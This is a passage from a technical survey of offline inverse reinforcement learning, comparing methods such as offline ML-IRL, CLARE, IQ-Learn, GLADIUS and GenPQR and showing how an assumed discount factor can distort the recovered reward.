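| Robot | Demonstrator | Cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Offline ML-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,512 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 / 2,888 / 3,350 | 2,453 / 3,046 / 3,347 |
| Half-cheetah | 12,175 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 / 437 / 623 | 7,641 / 9,237 / 11,231 |
| Walker2d | 5,384 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 / 292 / 960 | 3,989 / 3,995 / 4,201 |

Offline ML-IRL has the best score in six of the nine settings and loses all three on the hopper, two of them narrowly. Its score hardly depends on the number of demonstrations. On the half-cheetah with medium transitions, it scores 7,690 with one demonstration, 7,641 with five and 7,706 with ten, whereas better transitions add more than 3,000 points. The model, or the region where the penalty lets the policy go, seems to limit performance more than the number of demonstrations does. Cloning and ValueDICE use only the demonstrations,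 so part of offline ML-IRL's advantage over them comes from a large extra dataset. With ten demonstrations, cloning beats offline ML-IRL on the hopper with two of the three transition sets.

### How the penalty changes the reward

The simulated agent maximises r + U, so the likelihood depends on r and U only through their sum. If the reward function is flexible enough, fitting it will produce whatever r makes the sum match the demonstrator's behaviour. The fitted r then offsets any penalty on an action with extra reward for the same action.

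In the three-state example, the penalty on waiting can account for everything the demonstrator did, which leaves no goal in the recovered reward. Suppose the model is right about "stay" but not certain, so U is −0.1 for "stay" in both states and 0 for "go". If the reward for "stay" is kept at 0, the best fit is now −0.1 for moving from S to M and 0 for entering G. Together with the penalty, this is the "cost per step" reward from the previous section, so it reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly. But an agent that plans with the recovered reward alone gets −0.1 for leaving S and no positive reward anywhere, so it stays in S forever.

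The example is extreme because the penalty equals the amount each step subtracts from the reward, and Zeng and colleagues don't measure the size of the effect for their robots. They test the recovered reward by using it to relabel a second dataset, but they again use MOPO with its penalty. Anyone who reuses a reward fitted this way should at least store the penalty with it, and shouldn't interpret the reward for a poorly covered action as a preference.

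### CLARE

Yue and colleagues address a problem they call reward extrapolation error. A neural network fitted to a few demonstrations also assigns rewards to states that no demonstration contains, and those rewards can be arbitrary. Optimizing a policy for high reward will then lead it to states whose rewards are wrongly high. CLARE (conservative model-based reward learning) therefore builds conservatism into the reward instead of adding a separate penalty.

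The method alternates between improving a policy in a learned model and updating the reward. Each reward update lowers the reward on state-action pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises it on pairs in the data. This is the same likelihood gradient as before, except for a new weight β(s, a) on every logged pair, whether it comes from the demonstrator or from lower-quality data. With all weights at zero, the method reduces to ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

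To choose the weights, Yue and colleagues bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the demonstrator. With rewards between −1 and 1, and returns measured as a discounted average per step, the gap is at most

The expression is the sum of three terms. The first is C times the average model error where the policy goes, with C = 2γ/(1 − γ). The second is twice the distance from the policy's visits to the demonstrator's logged visits. The third is twice the distance from the logged visits to the demonstrator's true visits.

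The errors and distances are total variation distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound suggests that the policy should resemble the demonstrator except where the model is inaccurate, but it is numerically weak. At γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the experiments, C is 198, so an average model error of 0.01 adds 1.98 to the bound, while the gap can't exceed 2 anyway.

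In practice, the analyst sets a threshold u on model uncertainty, and any demonstrator pair above it loses its weight. CLARE spreads the lost weight evenly over all logged pairs below the threshold, whoever produced them. Suppose there are 100 demonstrator pairs and 900 others, and that 20 of the demonstrator pairs are above the threshold and 600 of all 1,000 pairs are below it. Each demonstrator pair starts with a weight of 1/100. The 20 pairs above the threshold lose a total of 0.2, so each of the 600 gains 0.2/600, or about 0.0003.

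The reward on those 600 pairs rises because the model predicts them well, not because the demonstrator preferred them. This makes the policy safer, but the reward then mixes what the demonstrator wanted with how well the model predicts each pair. The reward tends to offset the conservatism in offline ML-IRL and includes it in CLARE, so neither method's reward reflects only the demonstrator's goal.

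In tests with only 10,000 logged pairs, CLARE had the highest score of six methods in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was the hopper with pure expert data, where IQ-Learn, a method without a dynamics model, scored 2,854 to CLARE's 2,605. On the half-cheetah, CLARE scored 4,975 with 10,000 expert pairs, less than half the expert's 10,749, and 11,122 with 100,000 expert pairs and 50,000 medium ones. Yue and colleagues also trained a new agent in the real environment on the recovered reward. It learned well, and more steadily than an agent trained on the true reward, which they attribute to CLARE's conservatism. This is better evidence about the reward than a policy's score alone, because the new agent has to learn from the reward without the original policy, although the test used the same environment that produced the log.

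These results are hard to reconcile with the half-cheetah scores below 1,000 that Zeng and colleagues report for CLARE. They attribute the low scores to CLARE's objective, which is to match a mixture of all the data, so a few thousand demonstrator steps have little influence among a million others. This explanation is plausible, because the imbalance was much milder in Yue and colleagues' own test, which used 5,000 expert pairs and 50,000 medium ones and scored 4,978. Yue and colleagues also tried putting a conservative planner, COMBO, inside maximum-entropy IRL, and got scores close to zero on nearly every task. It is unclear why this failed when Offline ML-IRL, a very similar combination, works. The reason may be that Offline ML-IRL had up to a hundred times as many transitions from which to learn the dynamics, but none of these papers tests this.

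### Inferring what the demonstrator believed

Both methods assume that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, and both need a hand-made measure of uncertainty. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption and the measure together. They treat the demonstrator as planning with its own beliefs about the dynamics, and estimate the beliefs and the reward at once. Their objective adds two terms:

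average log-probability of the logged actions + λ × average log-probability of the logged transitions under the believed dynamics.

The number λ comes from a prior and expresses how accurate the analyst takes the demonstrator's beliefs to be.

With a small λ, the fit has too much freedom. A person who buys lottery tickets may care a great deal about the prize or may overestimate the chance of winning, and we can't tell which from the purchases alone. Wei and colleagues show this in a five-by-five grid where the demonstrator walks from one corner to the opposite corner. With λ = 0.001, the fitted beliefs include impossible diagonal steps, mostly towards the goal, and the reward is high even for squares far from the goal. With λ = 0.5 or 10, these steps are rarer, and only squares near the goal get a high reward. A standard two-stage fit, which learns the dynamics first and then freezes them,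 also spreads the reward too widely. Every version puts the highest reward in the correct corner.

A large λ makes the believed dynamics match the data wherever there are data. Elsewhere the dynamics are unconstrained by the data, and the likelihood rises when V(s₀), the value the simulated agent expects, falls. Fitting therefore produces a model in which unfamiliar actions lead to bad outcomes. This has the useful side effect that the agent learns to avoid those actions without a separate penalty. However, as with the penalty in offline ML-IRL, pessimistic dynamics can account for some of the behavior that the reward should explain.

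The analyst still needs an accurate model of the dynamics. Wei and colleagues bound the difference in return between the fitted policy and the demonstrator. The term for dynamics errors in this bound grows with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The bound also assumes that the fitted policy never visits any state-action pair vastly more often than the demonstrator does.

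On the same robots with ten demonstrations, one of the method's two versions scored best in six of nine settings, compared with baseline scores taken from Zeng and colleagues. Offline ML-IRL was clearly better on the half-cheetah with medium-replay transitions, where Wei and colleagues suspect that the worst-case dynamics were too pessimistic. The fuller version usually scored higher than the simplified one, but its performance could swing between near-optimal and mediocre during training, so an analyst who can't test in the environment would not know when to stop.

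### An older estimator with conservatism added?

Kang argues that offline ML-IRL is essentially a neural version of a method that the economists Hotz and Miller published in 1993, with a conservatism penalty as its one substantive addition. Hotz and Miller estimated the dynamics and the choice probabilities from data, then calculated the reward in closed form, much as in the anchor method. Offline ML-IRL also estimates the dynamics first, then alternates between values and rewards. In Kang's view, it has the same weaknesses as the older method, especially the need to estimate dynamics in many dimensions.

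The comparison is useful, but offline ML-IRL seems more similar to Rust's earlier method. Rust proposed a reward, solved the whole planning problem for it, computed the likelihood of the log and repeated. Offline ML-IRL does the same with an estimated model, but only partly solves the planning problem each time. Hotz and Miller's closed-form calculation avoids solving a planning problem for each proposed reward. Kang notes this difference himself, and complains that offline ML-IRL goes back to nesting planning inside the search for a reward.

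Two details of his account also don't match the 2024 paper. He describes a guarantee on the squared error of the reward, but the paper's theorems concern the likelihood. He compares the penalty to one that lowers value estimates outside the data, but the published method subtracts model uncertainty from the reward.

Kang's main point, that conservatism adds no information about what the demonstrator wanted, is correct. Hotz and Miller's method uses an anchor action to choose among the rewards that fit. Offline ML-IRL has no such step, so which of those rewards it recovers depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and the penalty. Kang also says that the penalty is independent of the estimator and could be added to any method. This is true of the software, but the recovered reward does depend on the penalty. In the example above, adding the penalty made the reward lose its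 goal.

### What a benchmark score shows about a reward

The scores in these papers are true returns, mostly of the policy produced by the fitting. A high score shows that the model, the penalty and the reward together produced competent behaviour. Cloning and ValueDICE also score well on the hopper, without recovering a reward. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrator could come with the reward α log π, which only restates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. A low score is also ambiguous, because a good reward can produce a poor policy when the model is bad.

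The choice of demonstrators also makes the test easier. Zeng and colleagues trained them with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises return plus entropy. The behavioural model is therefore close to correct by construction, which it wouldn't be if the demonstrator were a surgeon or a driver.

Even as measures of behaviour, the scores are hard to compare between papers. With 10,000 expert steps on the half-cheetah, cloning scores 242 in Yue and colleagues' table and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues'. Yue and colleagues sampled individual steps at random instead of using whole runs, but that shouldn't hurt cloning, so the difference probably lies in the implementation. For two of the transition sets, Zeng and colleagues also report half-cheetah scores for CLARE that are identical to the second decimal with five and with ten demonstrations, so at least one score in each pair appears to have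 been copied.

Wei and colleagues' test on a 25-square grid is the most direct check in the three papers because it compares the recovered reward with the true one.

### Settings and warning signs

A practitioner has to choose several settings with little theory to go on. The published choices are a reasonable start.

| Setting | Published choice | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble size | CLARE trains seven networks and keeps the five with the lowest prediction error on held-out data | The networks are confident about states far from any data |
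| Penalty weight, or the bar u | CLARE tries u = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, where a lower bar is more conservative | Too weak: simulated runs collect far more fitted reward than the demonstrator's. Too strong: the policy never leaves the log, or unlogged actions end up with the highest rewards |
| Rollout length | CLARE simulates five steps at a time, starting from logged states | Simulated states drift into impossible values |
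| Pace of the reward | Offline ML-IRL makes one reward update per 20 simulated episodes | The policy's quality swings up and down |

The comparison of fitted rewards in the second row needs no access to the environment. After a successful fit, the two feature totals match, so the demonstrator's runs and the simulated runs should receive about the same reward. If the simulated runs keep receiving more, the policy is probably exploiting a flaw in the model. In offline ML-IRL, the comparison should include the penalty for both sets of runs.

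Short rollouts limit how far errors can build up. If each simulated step has a 1 per cent chance of going badly wrong, about 5 per cent of five-step rollouts contain such an error, compared with 63 per cent of hundred-step rollouts. But at γ = 0.99 the next hundred or so steps matter, and a five-step rollout covers few of them, so short rollouts restrict the discount factors an analyst can sensibly use.

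The best settings vary by task. With expert and random data, CLARE scored 453 on the half-cheetah with u = 0.4 and 1,119 with u = 0.6, but on the ant, a four-legged robot, 0.4 worked better. Yue and colleagues picked the u with the highest score in each experiment, which someone with only a log can't do because computing that score requires the true reward and the real environment. The nearest substitute is to hold back some demonstrations and choose the settings that make their actions most probable, but this can't detect a reward that has incorporated the penalty.

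## Fitting a reward without a model of the environment

The methods in the previous section learn a simulator that predicts the whole next state, down to every joint angle and speed. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the reward requires less than that. The formula from the section on what behaviour can reveal,

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ × expected V(s′),

involves the dynamics only through its last term, the average value of the next state. That is one number for each state and action, and an analyst can estimate it by regression on the next states in the log.

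The methods below follow the same steps as the anchor method, using a classifier to estimate the action probabilities. The logarithms of these probabilities give differences in long-run value, a normalisation fixes V, and the Bellman equation then gives the reward. The methods differ mainly in how they find V.

### IQ-Learn

Garg and colleagues introduced IQ-Learn in 2021. It trains a single function Q, which determines both the policy and the state value V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α). The analyst then computes the reward as Q(s, a) − γV(s′), averaged over next states.

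The training objective is the one behind the likelihood gradient in the previous section, the demonstrator's return minus V(s₀), with the reward written in terms of Q. Along any logged run that reaches its end, the V terms cancel:

Σ γᵗ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁) ] − V(s₀) = Σ γᵗ [ Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ) ] = α Σ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The right-hand side is the discounted log-probability of the logged actions, which is essentially what behaviour cloning maximises. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this link between IRL and cloning. The objective therefore does not determine V, which in IQ-Learn depends on a penalty on large rewards and on how the network happens to generalise.

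In the three-state example with α = 0.1, a weak penalty on the average squared reward gives 0.01 for "go" in both states, −0.09 for "stay" in S and −0.10 for "stay" in M. This result is very close to the reward that only penalizes waiting, because small negative rewards on a few actions have a lower mean square than one large positive reward.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately make a least-squares choice of this kind. It gives them a unique target, so they can measure the error in estimating it. They state that this selects one of the compatible rewards and doesn't remove the ambiguity.

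Any Q that IQ-Learn fits satisfies the Bellman equation for the reward computed from it, although a common objection is that it may not. The problem is that nothing constrains this reward to match the demonstrator's.

### The double-sampling bias

An anchor action provides that tie. Its reward is known, so an analyst can require Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected V(s′) whenever a is the anchor. The obvious way to enforce this is to take each logged anchor transition, compute r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) with the one next state that occurred, square it and minimise the average. But squaring a one-sample error adds a term:

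average of [ r + γV(s′) − Q ]² = [ r + γ × expected V(s′) − Q ]² + γ² × variance of V(s′).

Suppose an action has reward 0 and leads with equal probability to a state with value 1 or a state with value 0. At γ = 0.9, its correct Q-value is 0.45. A single sampled next state gives a target of either 0.9 or 0, so the squared error is always 0.2025, even though the Bellman error is zero. An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error would need two independent next states from the same state and action, which is called double sampling, but a log usually contains only one.

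The extra term biases the fit because it depends on V, which the analyst is fitting. Minimising it pulls the values of possible next states together. The three-state world is deterministic, so it has no such variance. Suppose instead that "stay" in S leads to M half the time, and that the fit matches the choice frequencies exactly and then picks V to minimise the average squared one-sample error on "stay". Even with unlimited data, the fit gives a reward of 0.93 for entering G instead of 1, and 0.02 for moving from S to M instead of 0. The bias is this small only because S and M have nearly equal values, 1.00 and 1.04.

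### GLADIUS

*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) corrects the bias with a second function, ζ(s, a), trained to predict the value of the next state. Its algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between two updates.

1. **Update ζ.** Move ζ(s, a) towards V(s′) on a batch of logged transitions. The best possible ζ is the average next value, and its remaining squared error is the variance.
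2. **Update Q.** Lower the sum of two losses. One is the negative log-probability of the logged actions. The other applies only to anchor transitions and is [ r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) ]² − γ² [ V(s′) − ζ(s, a) ]².

The subtracted term cancels the variance on average. After training, the reward is Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a). In a deterministic environment, ζ is unnecessary.

The main test is a simulated version of Rust's bus problem. Keeping a bus on the road costs 1 per unit of mileage, and replacing its engine costs 5. Mileage rises by a random 1 to 4 units, and replacement resets it to 1. The discount factor is 0.95, and each run contains 100 decisions. Kang and colleagues gave Rust's method and offline ML-IRL the true transition probabilities and the correct linear form of the reward. The table shows the average percentage error in the reward.

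| Runs | Rust's method | Offline ML-IRL | GLADIUS | Cloning | IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.44 | 80.6 | 114.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 72.2 | 113.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.12 | 46.5 | 119.2 |

A reward of zero everywhere would score 100, so IQ-Learn did worse than no estimate. But the comparison puts IQ-Learn at a disadvantage because it uses no anchor, and without one, even a reward that explained every choice perfectly could miss the true values by this much. The runs were also done by Kang and colleagues, who proposed a competing method. They found IQ-Learn about as good as the others at imitation, which it was built for. With fifteen demonstrations of a simulated lunar landing, it earned 106.5 per cent of the expert's return, compared with 106.1 for GLADIUS and 107.4 for cloning.

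Surprisingly, GLADIUS beat two methods that had the right dynamics and the right formula. Kang and colleagues point out that most logged decisions are at low mileages, where the network fits especially well. A simpler reason may be that replacement was the anchor, so GLADIUS received its reward of −5 as an input. A published run with 1,000 buses suggests this, because GLADIUS's replacement reward is within 0.02 of −5 at every mileage up to 10, including mileages with very few cases. The other two methods had to estimate that reward. Their errors in that run are nearly all the same overstatement of about 1 per cent, and a known replacement cost would have removed most of it.

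If replacement was the anchor, the basic test is also a weak check of the bias correction. Replacement always leads to mileage 1, so the value of the next state has no variance to correct.

In a harder version of the test, Kang and colleagues added irrelevant variables to the state, each with about 20 possible values, without telling the algorithm that they were irrelevant. With 1,000 runs, the error was 1.2 per cent for two such variables and 11.4 per cent for a hundred. No method that tabulates transition probabilities could handle a state space of that size.

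GLADIUS estimates rewards poorly where the log has little data. With 50 runs, it estimated the reward for continuing to drive at mileage 10 as −13.7, while the true reward is −10. The two methods that assumed a linear reward estimated −9.6 and −9.7.

### Classification and repeated regression

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents GenPQR, a method that needs no second function and no joint training. GenPQR starts from the log-probability reward α log π and converts it into the compatible reward whose average in each state s, under a reference policy μ, is a known number g(s). When there is an anchor action, μ always takes it.

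1. **Classify.** Fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state, and take α times its log-probabilities, u(s, a).
2. **Regress, repeatedly.** Start with Q = 0. For each logged transition compute the target u(s, a) − g(s) + γ × (the average of Q(s′, ·) under μ), regress the targets on (s, a), and use the fitted function as the next Q.
3. **Read off the reward.** It is Q(s, a), minus the average of Q(s, ·) under μ, plus g(s).

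In the three-state world with "stay" as the anchor, step 2 computes the total reward an agent would collect if its reward were α log π and it stayed forever after its first action. Staying in M gives −0.104 per step, or −1.043 in total. Going to G gives −0.043 once. The difference is 1.00, the true reward for entering G. In S, staying forever gives −0.986 in total. Going to M and staying there gives the same total (−0.047 − 0.9 × 1.043), so the reward for moving from S to M is 0.

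The regressions avoid the double-sampling bias because each round holds the previous Q fixed while it computes the targets. The targets are noisy, but the fit can't change the noise, so ordinary regression finds their mean. The method can need many rounds, because an error in the starting Q shrinks by a factor of γ per round. Reducing the error to 1 per cent of its initial size takes 44 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 459 at γ = 0.99. Kang and colleagues also warn that repeated fitting can diverge even with unlimited data. The guarantees for GenPQR rule out this divergence by assuming that the regression class can represent each round's targets, at least approximately, and that the log has enough coverage.

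Coverage depends on the reference policy as well as the demonstrator. The demonstrator must take the reference actions often enough, and the log must contain the states that the reference policy reaches in the long run. For the buses, "never replace" is a bad reference because it leads to mileage 20 and stays there, while the logged buses hardly ever get past 10. "Always replace" stays at mileage 1, which the log covers well, but it fails the theorem's further requirement that the reference policy's long-run states include those reached in the log. A mixture of both actions can meet all the conditions, but the analyst would then have to know the average of the two rewards at every mileage, which is harder to defend than a single known cost.

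The experiments compare GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates values from anchor transitions alone, in a simulated environment with deterministic transitions. Both methods received the same estimated policy. With 200 runs and a rarely chosen anchor, the mean squared error of the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 runs and a commonly chosen anchor, it was 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The number of actions mattered more. With 40 actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5 because its regressions use every transition.

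A last experiment replaced the anchor with a second dataset of runs that recorded states and noisy rewards but no actions. A regression on this data can estimate the average reward in each state. With 20 actions and 5,000 such runs, the error fell to 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a correct anchor. A hospital that records outcomes but not treatments might have data like this.

### Confidence intervals and rates

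None of these estimates comes with a margin of error. Van der Laan and colleagues provide one for quantities that depend on the reward: the value of a given policy, the value the demonstrator could achieve if some actions became unavailable, or coefficients that summarise a normalised reward.

Inserting machine-learning estimates directly into the formula for such a quantity doesn't give a reliable confidence interval. Flexible learners smooth their estimates, and the resulting bias can shrink more slowly than the random error, which leaves the interval centred in the wrong place. Van der Laan and colleagues add a correction, computed from the same data, that cancels the leading part of the bias. The corrected estimate is approximately normal, with a spread proportional to 1/√n for n independent runs, so 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95 per cent interval.

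The coefficients and any policy values stated in terms of the normalised reward require a normalisation. The theory always treats the discount factor as known. It also assumes a minimum probability for every action and positive lower bounds on the densities of states and transitions. Taken literally, the density assumption excludes the three-state world, where each action can lead to only one place. The intervals account only for sampling error. If "stay" takes effort and the analyst has set its reward to 0, more data will narrow the interval around a wrong answer.

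Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 1/n convergence rate is for a squared error, so it matches the 1/√N rate that Kang and colleagues prove for the error in Q itself, where N is the number of transitions. GLADIUS also has an error from stopping after finitely many gradient steps. The bound on this error shrinks in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps. The proof covers linear functions and sufficiently wide networks, whereas the bus experiments used networks with two layers of ten units.

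GenPQR's bound multiplies errors in the estimated log-probabilities by roughly 1/(1 − γ), or 100 at γ = 0.99, and by more if coverage is poor. The bound also grows as the rarest action becomes rarer. Belomestny and colleagues account for the dependence between successive steps of one long run, which the other analyses mostly avoid. They prove an upper bound on the error of their least-squares reward, and a lower bound that no estimator can beat when the shaping is fixed in advance.

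### Choosing between these methods and a learned simulator

| Method | Inputs besides the discount factor | Main assumptions | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | The log and a penalty on rewards | Soft-optimal demonstrator | A policy and one compatible reward |
| GLADIUS | The log and the anchor's reward in every state | Finitely many actions; the anchor is common in the log | The normalised reward in states the demonstrator reaches |
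| GenPQR | The log and the average reward under a reference policy | The log covers the reference policy; the regressions can fit their targets | The normalised reward, with an error bound |
| van der Laan and colleagues | Independent runs and, for some targets, a normalisation | Every action and state has a minimum probability | A policy value or coefficient, with a confidence interval |
| Offline ML-IRL, CLARE | Demonstrations, other transitions and an uncertainty penalty | The simulator is accurate where the demonstrator goes | A policy, a simulator and a reward that the penalty affects |

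GenPQR or GLADIUS is probably a good place to start when the analyst has a credible anchor, the list of actions is manageable and the demonstrator varies their choices. Economic data often meet these conditions. Both methods make the normalisation explicit, so a critic can dispute it, whereas offline ML-IRL does not. GenPQR also extends to continuous actions, at least in theory. It is less clear how much accuracy offline ML-IRL would lose with a learned simulator, because it had the true dynamics in the bus test.

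Whether the analyst needs a model also depends on how the reward will be used. If a firm plans to offer a discount, the analyst can add it to the recovered rewards, attach the adjusted rewards to the logged transitions and run an ordinary offline learning algorithm without a simulator. If the dynamics will change, Kang and colleagues accept that someone has to model them, so a model-free fit only postpones that work.

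For robot demonstrations, methods that learn a simulator are more suitable than methods that don't. Methods without a simulator depend on how often the demonstrator makes each mistake, and a skilled controller rarely makes any. Its action is also a list of torques, with no natural "do nothing". Offline ML-IRL and CLARE can also learn the dynamics from a million transitions produced by worse controllers, and their penalties offer some protection where data are scarce. GLADIUS and GenPQR have no such penalty and extrapolate for actions that the log hardly contains, so the analyst has to check how often an action appears before using its estimate.

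## How the assumed discount factor changes the recovered reward

Every method in the previous two sections takes a discount factor as an input. The log doesn't contain the demonstrator's own factor, γ0, so the analyst must assume a value, γ̂, and usually picks it fairly arbitrarily. A wrong choice can shift the recovered reward from the goal to the steps that lead there. It can also produce a reward that fits the log perfectly but leads a planner to choose the wrong actions.

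### Distant goals and short horizons

A reward 20 steps ahead keeps 12 per cent of its weight at γ = 0.9 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12) and 82 per cent at γ = 0.99. The effective horizons are about 10 and 100 steps, so an agent with the lower factor will give up much less immediate reward for a distant one.

IRL works backwards from behavior to reward. Suppose the log shows someone walking 20 steps to a goal, and the analyst assumes that this person hardly cares what happens 20 steps ahead. A reward at the goal alone then can't explain the walking, so the fit has to add rewards along the way.

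The three-state world illustrates the effect. The choice frequencies of the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 10 imply that "go" is better than "stay" by 0.09 in S and by 0.1 in M. As before, we set the reward for "stay" to 0. Waiting one step then reduces a state's value by a fraction 1 − γ̂, so the fitted value of M is 0.1/(1 − γ̂) and that of S is 0.09/(1 − γ̂). The reward for entering G equals the value of M. The reward for moving from S to M is the value of S minus γ̂ times the value of M.

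| Assumed γ̂ | Moves from S to M | Enters G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 (true) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 | −0.9 | 10 |

Each of the four rewards fits the frequencies exactly under its own γ̂. At γ̂ = 0, the recovered reward for reaching M is almost as high as the reward for reaching G. At γ̂ = 0.99, the error has the opposite sign. An agent that patient would have left S slightly more often than the logged agent did, so the fit adds a spurious cost to the first step.

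This gets worse in longer tasks. Consider a longer version of the world, a corridor in which the goal's reward is 20 steps ahead at the start. If the analyst assumes γ̂ = 0.5 and allows a reward only at the goal, they will infer a reward of 0.2 from the demonstrator's choices next to the goal but about 25,500 from the choices at the start, so no single value fits both. If they allow rewards on every step, the fit gives 0.2 for the goal and a total of 0.70 for the 20 steps before it.

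The advantage reward, which gives 0 for "go" and penalises only "stay", fits at every assumed discount factor γ̂, including 0. Under this reward, the best achievable value is 0 in every state, so the future term in Bellman's equation vanishes. For a soft-optimal demonstrator, the reward α log π also fits at every discount factor. Setting V to zero in the earlier formula for compatible rewards removes the discount factor and leaves α log π. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also states the formula.

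The advantage reward has the same value for entering G as for moving from S to M. An analyst who assumes γ̂ = 0 can recover only this reward plus some constant for each state, because a demonstrator with no interest in the future must be choosing each action for its immediate reward. A low γ̂ can therefore obscure a high-level goal. The advantages still depend on the true goal, since they were calculated from it with γ0 = 0.9, but the reward no longer distinguishes entering G as the goal.

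### The leftover term

The advantage reward is at least harmless in the original world, where it ranks every policy correctly at γ0. Other rewards that fit at γ̂ are not harmless. Shaping with the assumed discount factor adds γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, which changes no behaviour at γ̂. Now suppose someone plans with the shaped reward at γ0. The added part splits in two:

γ̂Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ γ0Φ(s′) − Φ(s) ] + (γ̂ − γ0)Φ(s′).

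The bracketed term is ordinary shaping at γ0, which has no effect on the planner. The leftover term (γ̂ − γ0)Φ(s′) is a real reward or penalty that the agent receives every time it arrives in s′.

Such a mismatch can easily arise when an analyst fits the reward with a short horizon, because the learned simulator is reliable for only a few steps, and someone else then plans with a discount factor of 0.99. The same problem occurs even when γ̂ equals the demonstrator's true discount factor, if the planner uses a different one.

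For a worked case, let γ̂ = 0.5 and γ0 = 0.9, with Φ(M) = c and Φ = 0 elsewhere. An optimal demonstrator's log is compatible with the true reward at γ̂ = 0.5, and therefore with this shaped version too. Moving from S to M now earns 0.5c, entering G earns 1 − c, staying in M earns −0.5c, and staying in S still earns 0. At γ0 the route to G is worth

0.5c + 0.9(1 − c) = 0.9 − 0.4c.

For c above 2.25 this is negative, so the planner never leaves S. Skalse and Abate use a similar three-state construction. The agent chooses between a direct route and one through the middle state, and the leftover term reverses the choice.

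A negative c causes failure at a smaller magnitude. Staying in M then gives a positive reward at every step, which totals −5c when discounted at γ0, while entering G gives 1 − c. If c is below −0.25, the planner goes to M and stays there forever. In both cases its true return is 0 instead of 0.9, even though the environment is the one where the log was recorded and the reward explains the log perfectly.

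The same calculation for other values of γ̂ gives these limits:

| Assumed γ̂ | Never leaves S if Φ(M) is above | Waits in M forever if Φ(M) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | 9 | −1 |
| 0.89 | 90 | −10 |
| 0.899 | 900 | −100 |

Any error in γ̂, however small, can do damage for some Φ, but smaller errors need larger potentials to do so. The second limit is −(1 − γ0)/(γ0 − γ̂), so it depends on the error relative to 1 − γ0. Assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 shortens the effective horizon from 10 steps to about 9 and gives a limit of −10. The same size of error at 0.99, assuming 0.98, halves the horizon from 100 steps to 50 and gives a limit of −1.

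Potentials can also be large without being contrived. A natural size for Φ is that of a value function, and an agent that earns a steady reward at each step has a value of 1/(1 − γ0) times that reward. At γ0 = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.98, a potential of this size leaves a term as large as the reward per step, since 0.01 × 100 = 1.

### The theorems

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first general result. They showed that if the assumed and true discount factors differ at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one. This holds for any behavioural model that is invariant to potential shaping at its own discount factor, which includes the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models. It also requires that in at least one state the choice of action affects where the agent goes next (non-trivial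 dynamics).

This left open whether a small error in γ̂ would lead to only a small error in the reward. Skalse and Abate presumed that the optimal policies would be similar when the discount factors were close. Their 2024 paper on sensitivity shows that a small error in γ̂ does not guarantee a small error in the reward. It uses the distance described earlier, which is 0 for rewards that rank policies the same way, about 0.5 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for rewards that rank policies in reverse. A model is robust to within ε if every reward the analyst could infer is at most ε from the true one, both when the model is wrong in the specified way and when it is right. Skalse and Abate prove that, for any ε below 0.5, a shaping-invariant model with one discount factor is never robust to data from the same model with another, however close the two factors are and whichever discount factor one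 uses to compare the policies.

The leftover term explains the result. In the example, the rewards with c = 1,000 and c = −1,000 both fit the same log at γ̂ = 0.5. At γ0, however, the leftover term far outweighs the rest of the reward, so a planner using one reward avoids M in nearly all circumstances, while a planner using the other visits M as often as possible. In general, the rewards compatible with a log include pairs whose distance at another discount factor is arbitrarily close to 1. The true reward must therefore be roughly 0.5 or more away from at least one member of such a pair.

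If the comparison uses γ̂ instead, the ambiguity is in the true reward. Many possible true rewards produce the same behaviour at γ0, but some of them rank policies very differently at γ̂. The log is the same for all of them, so no single recovered reward can be close to them all. This half of the theorem matters less in practice, because an analyst who fits and plans at γ̂ in the original world still recovers the demonstrator's best actions. The recovered reward may, however, rank the other policies differently from the true reward.

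These theorems also assume that the demonstrator has a constant discount factor. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps ahead by roughly 1/(1 + kt). With k = 0.1, one step of delay reduces the weight by 9 per cent at first, but by only about 3 per cent when the reward is already 20 steps away, so no single γ̂ matches both. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) concludes that for such agents IRL generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. Even for constant discounting, published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, so errors much larger than 0.01 are realistic.

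### How far the usual restrictions help

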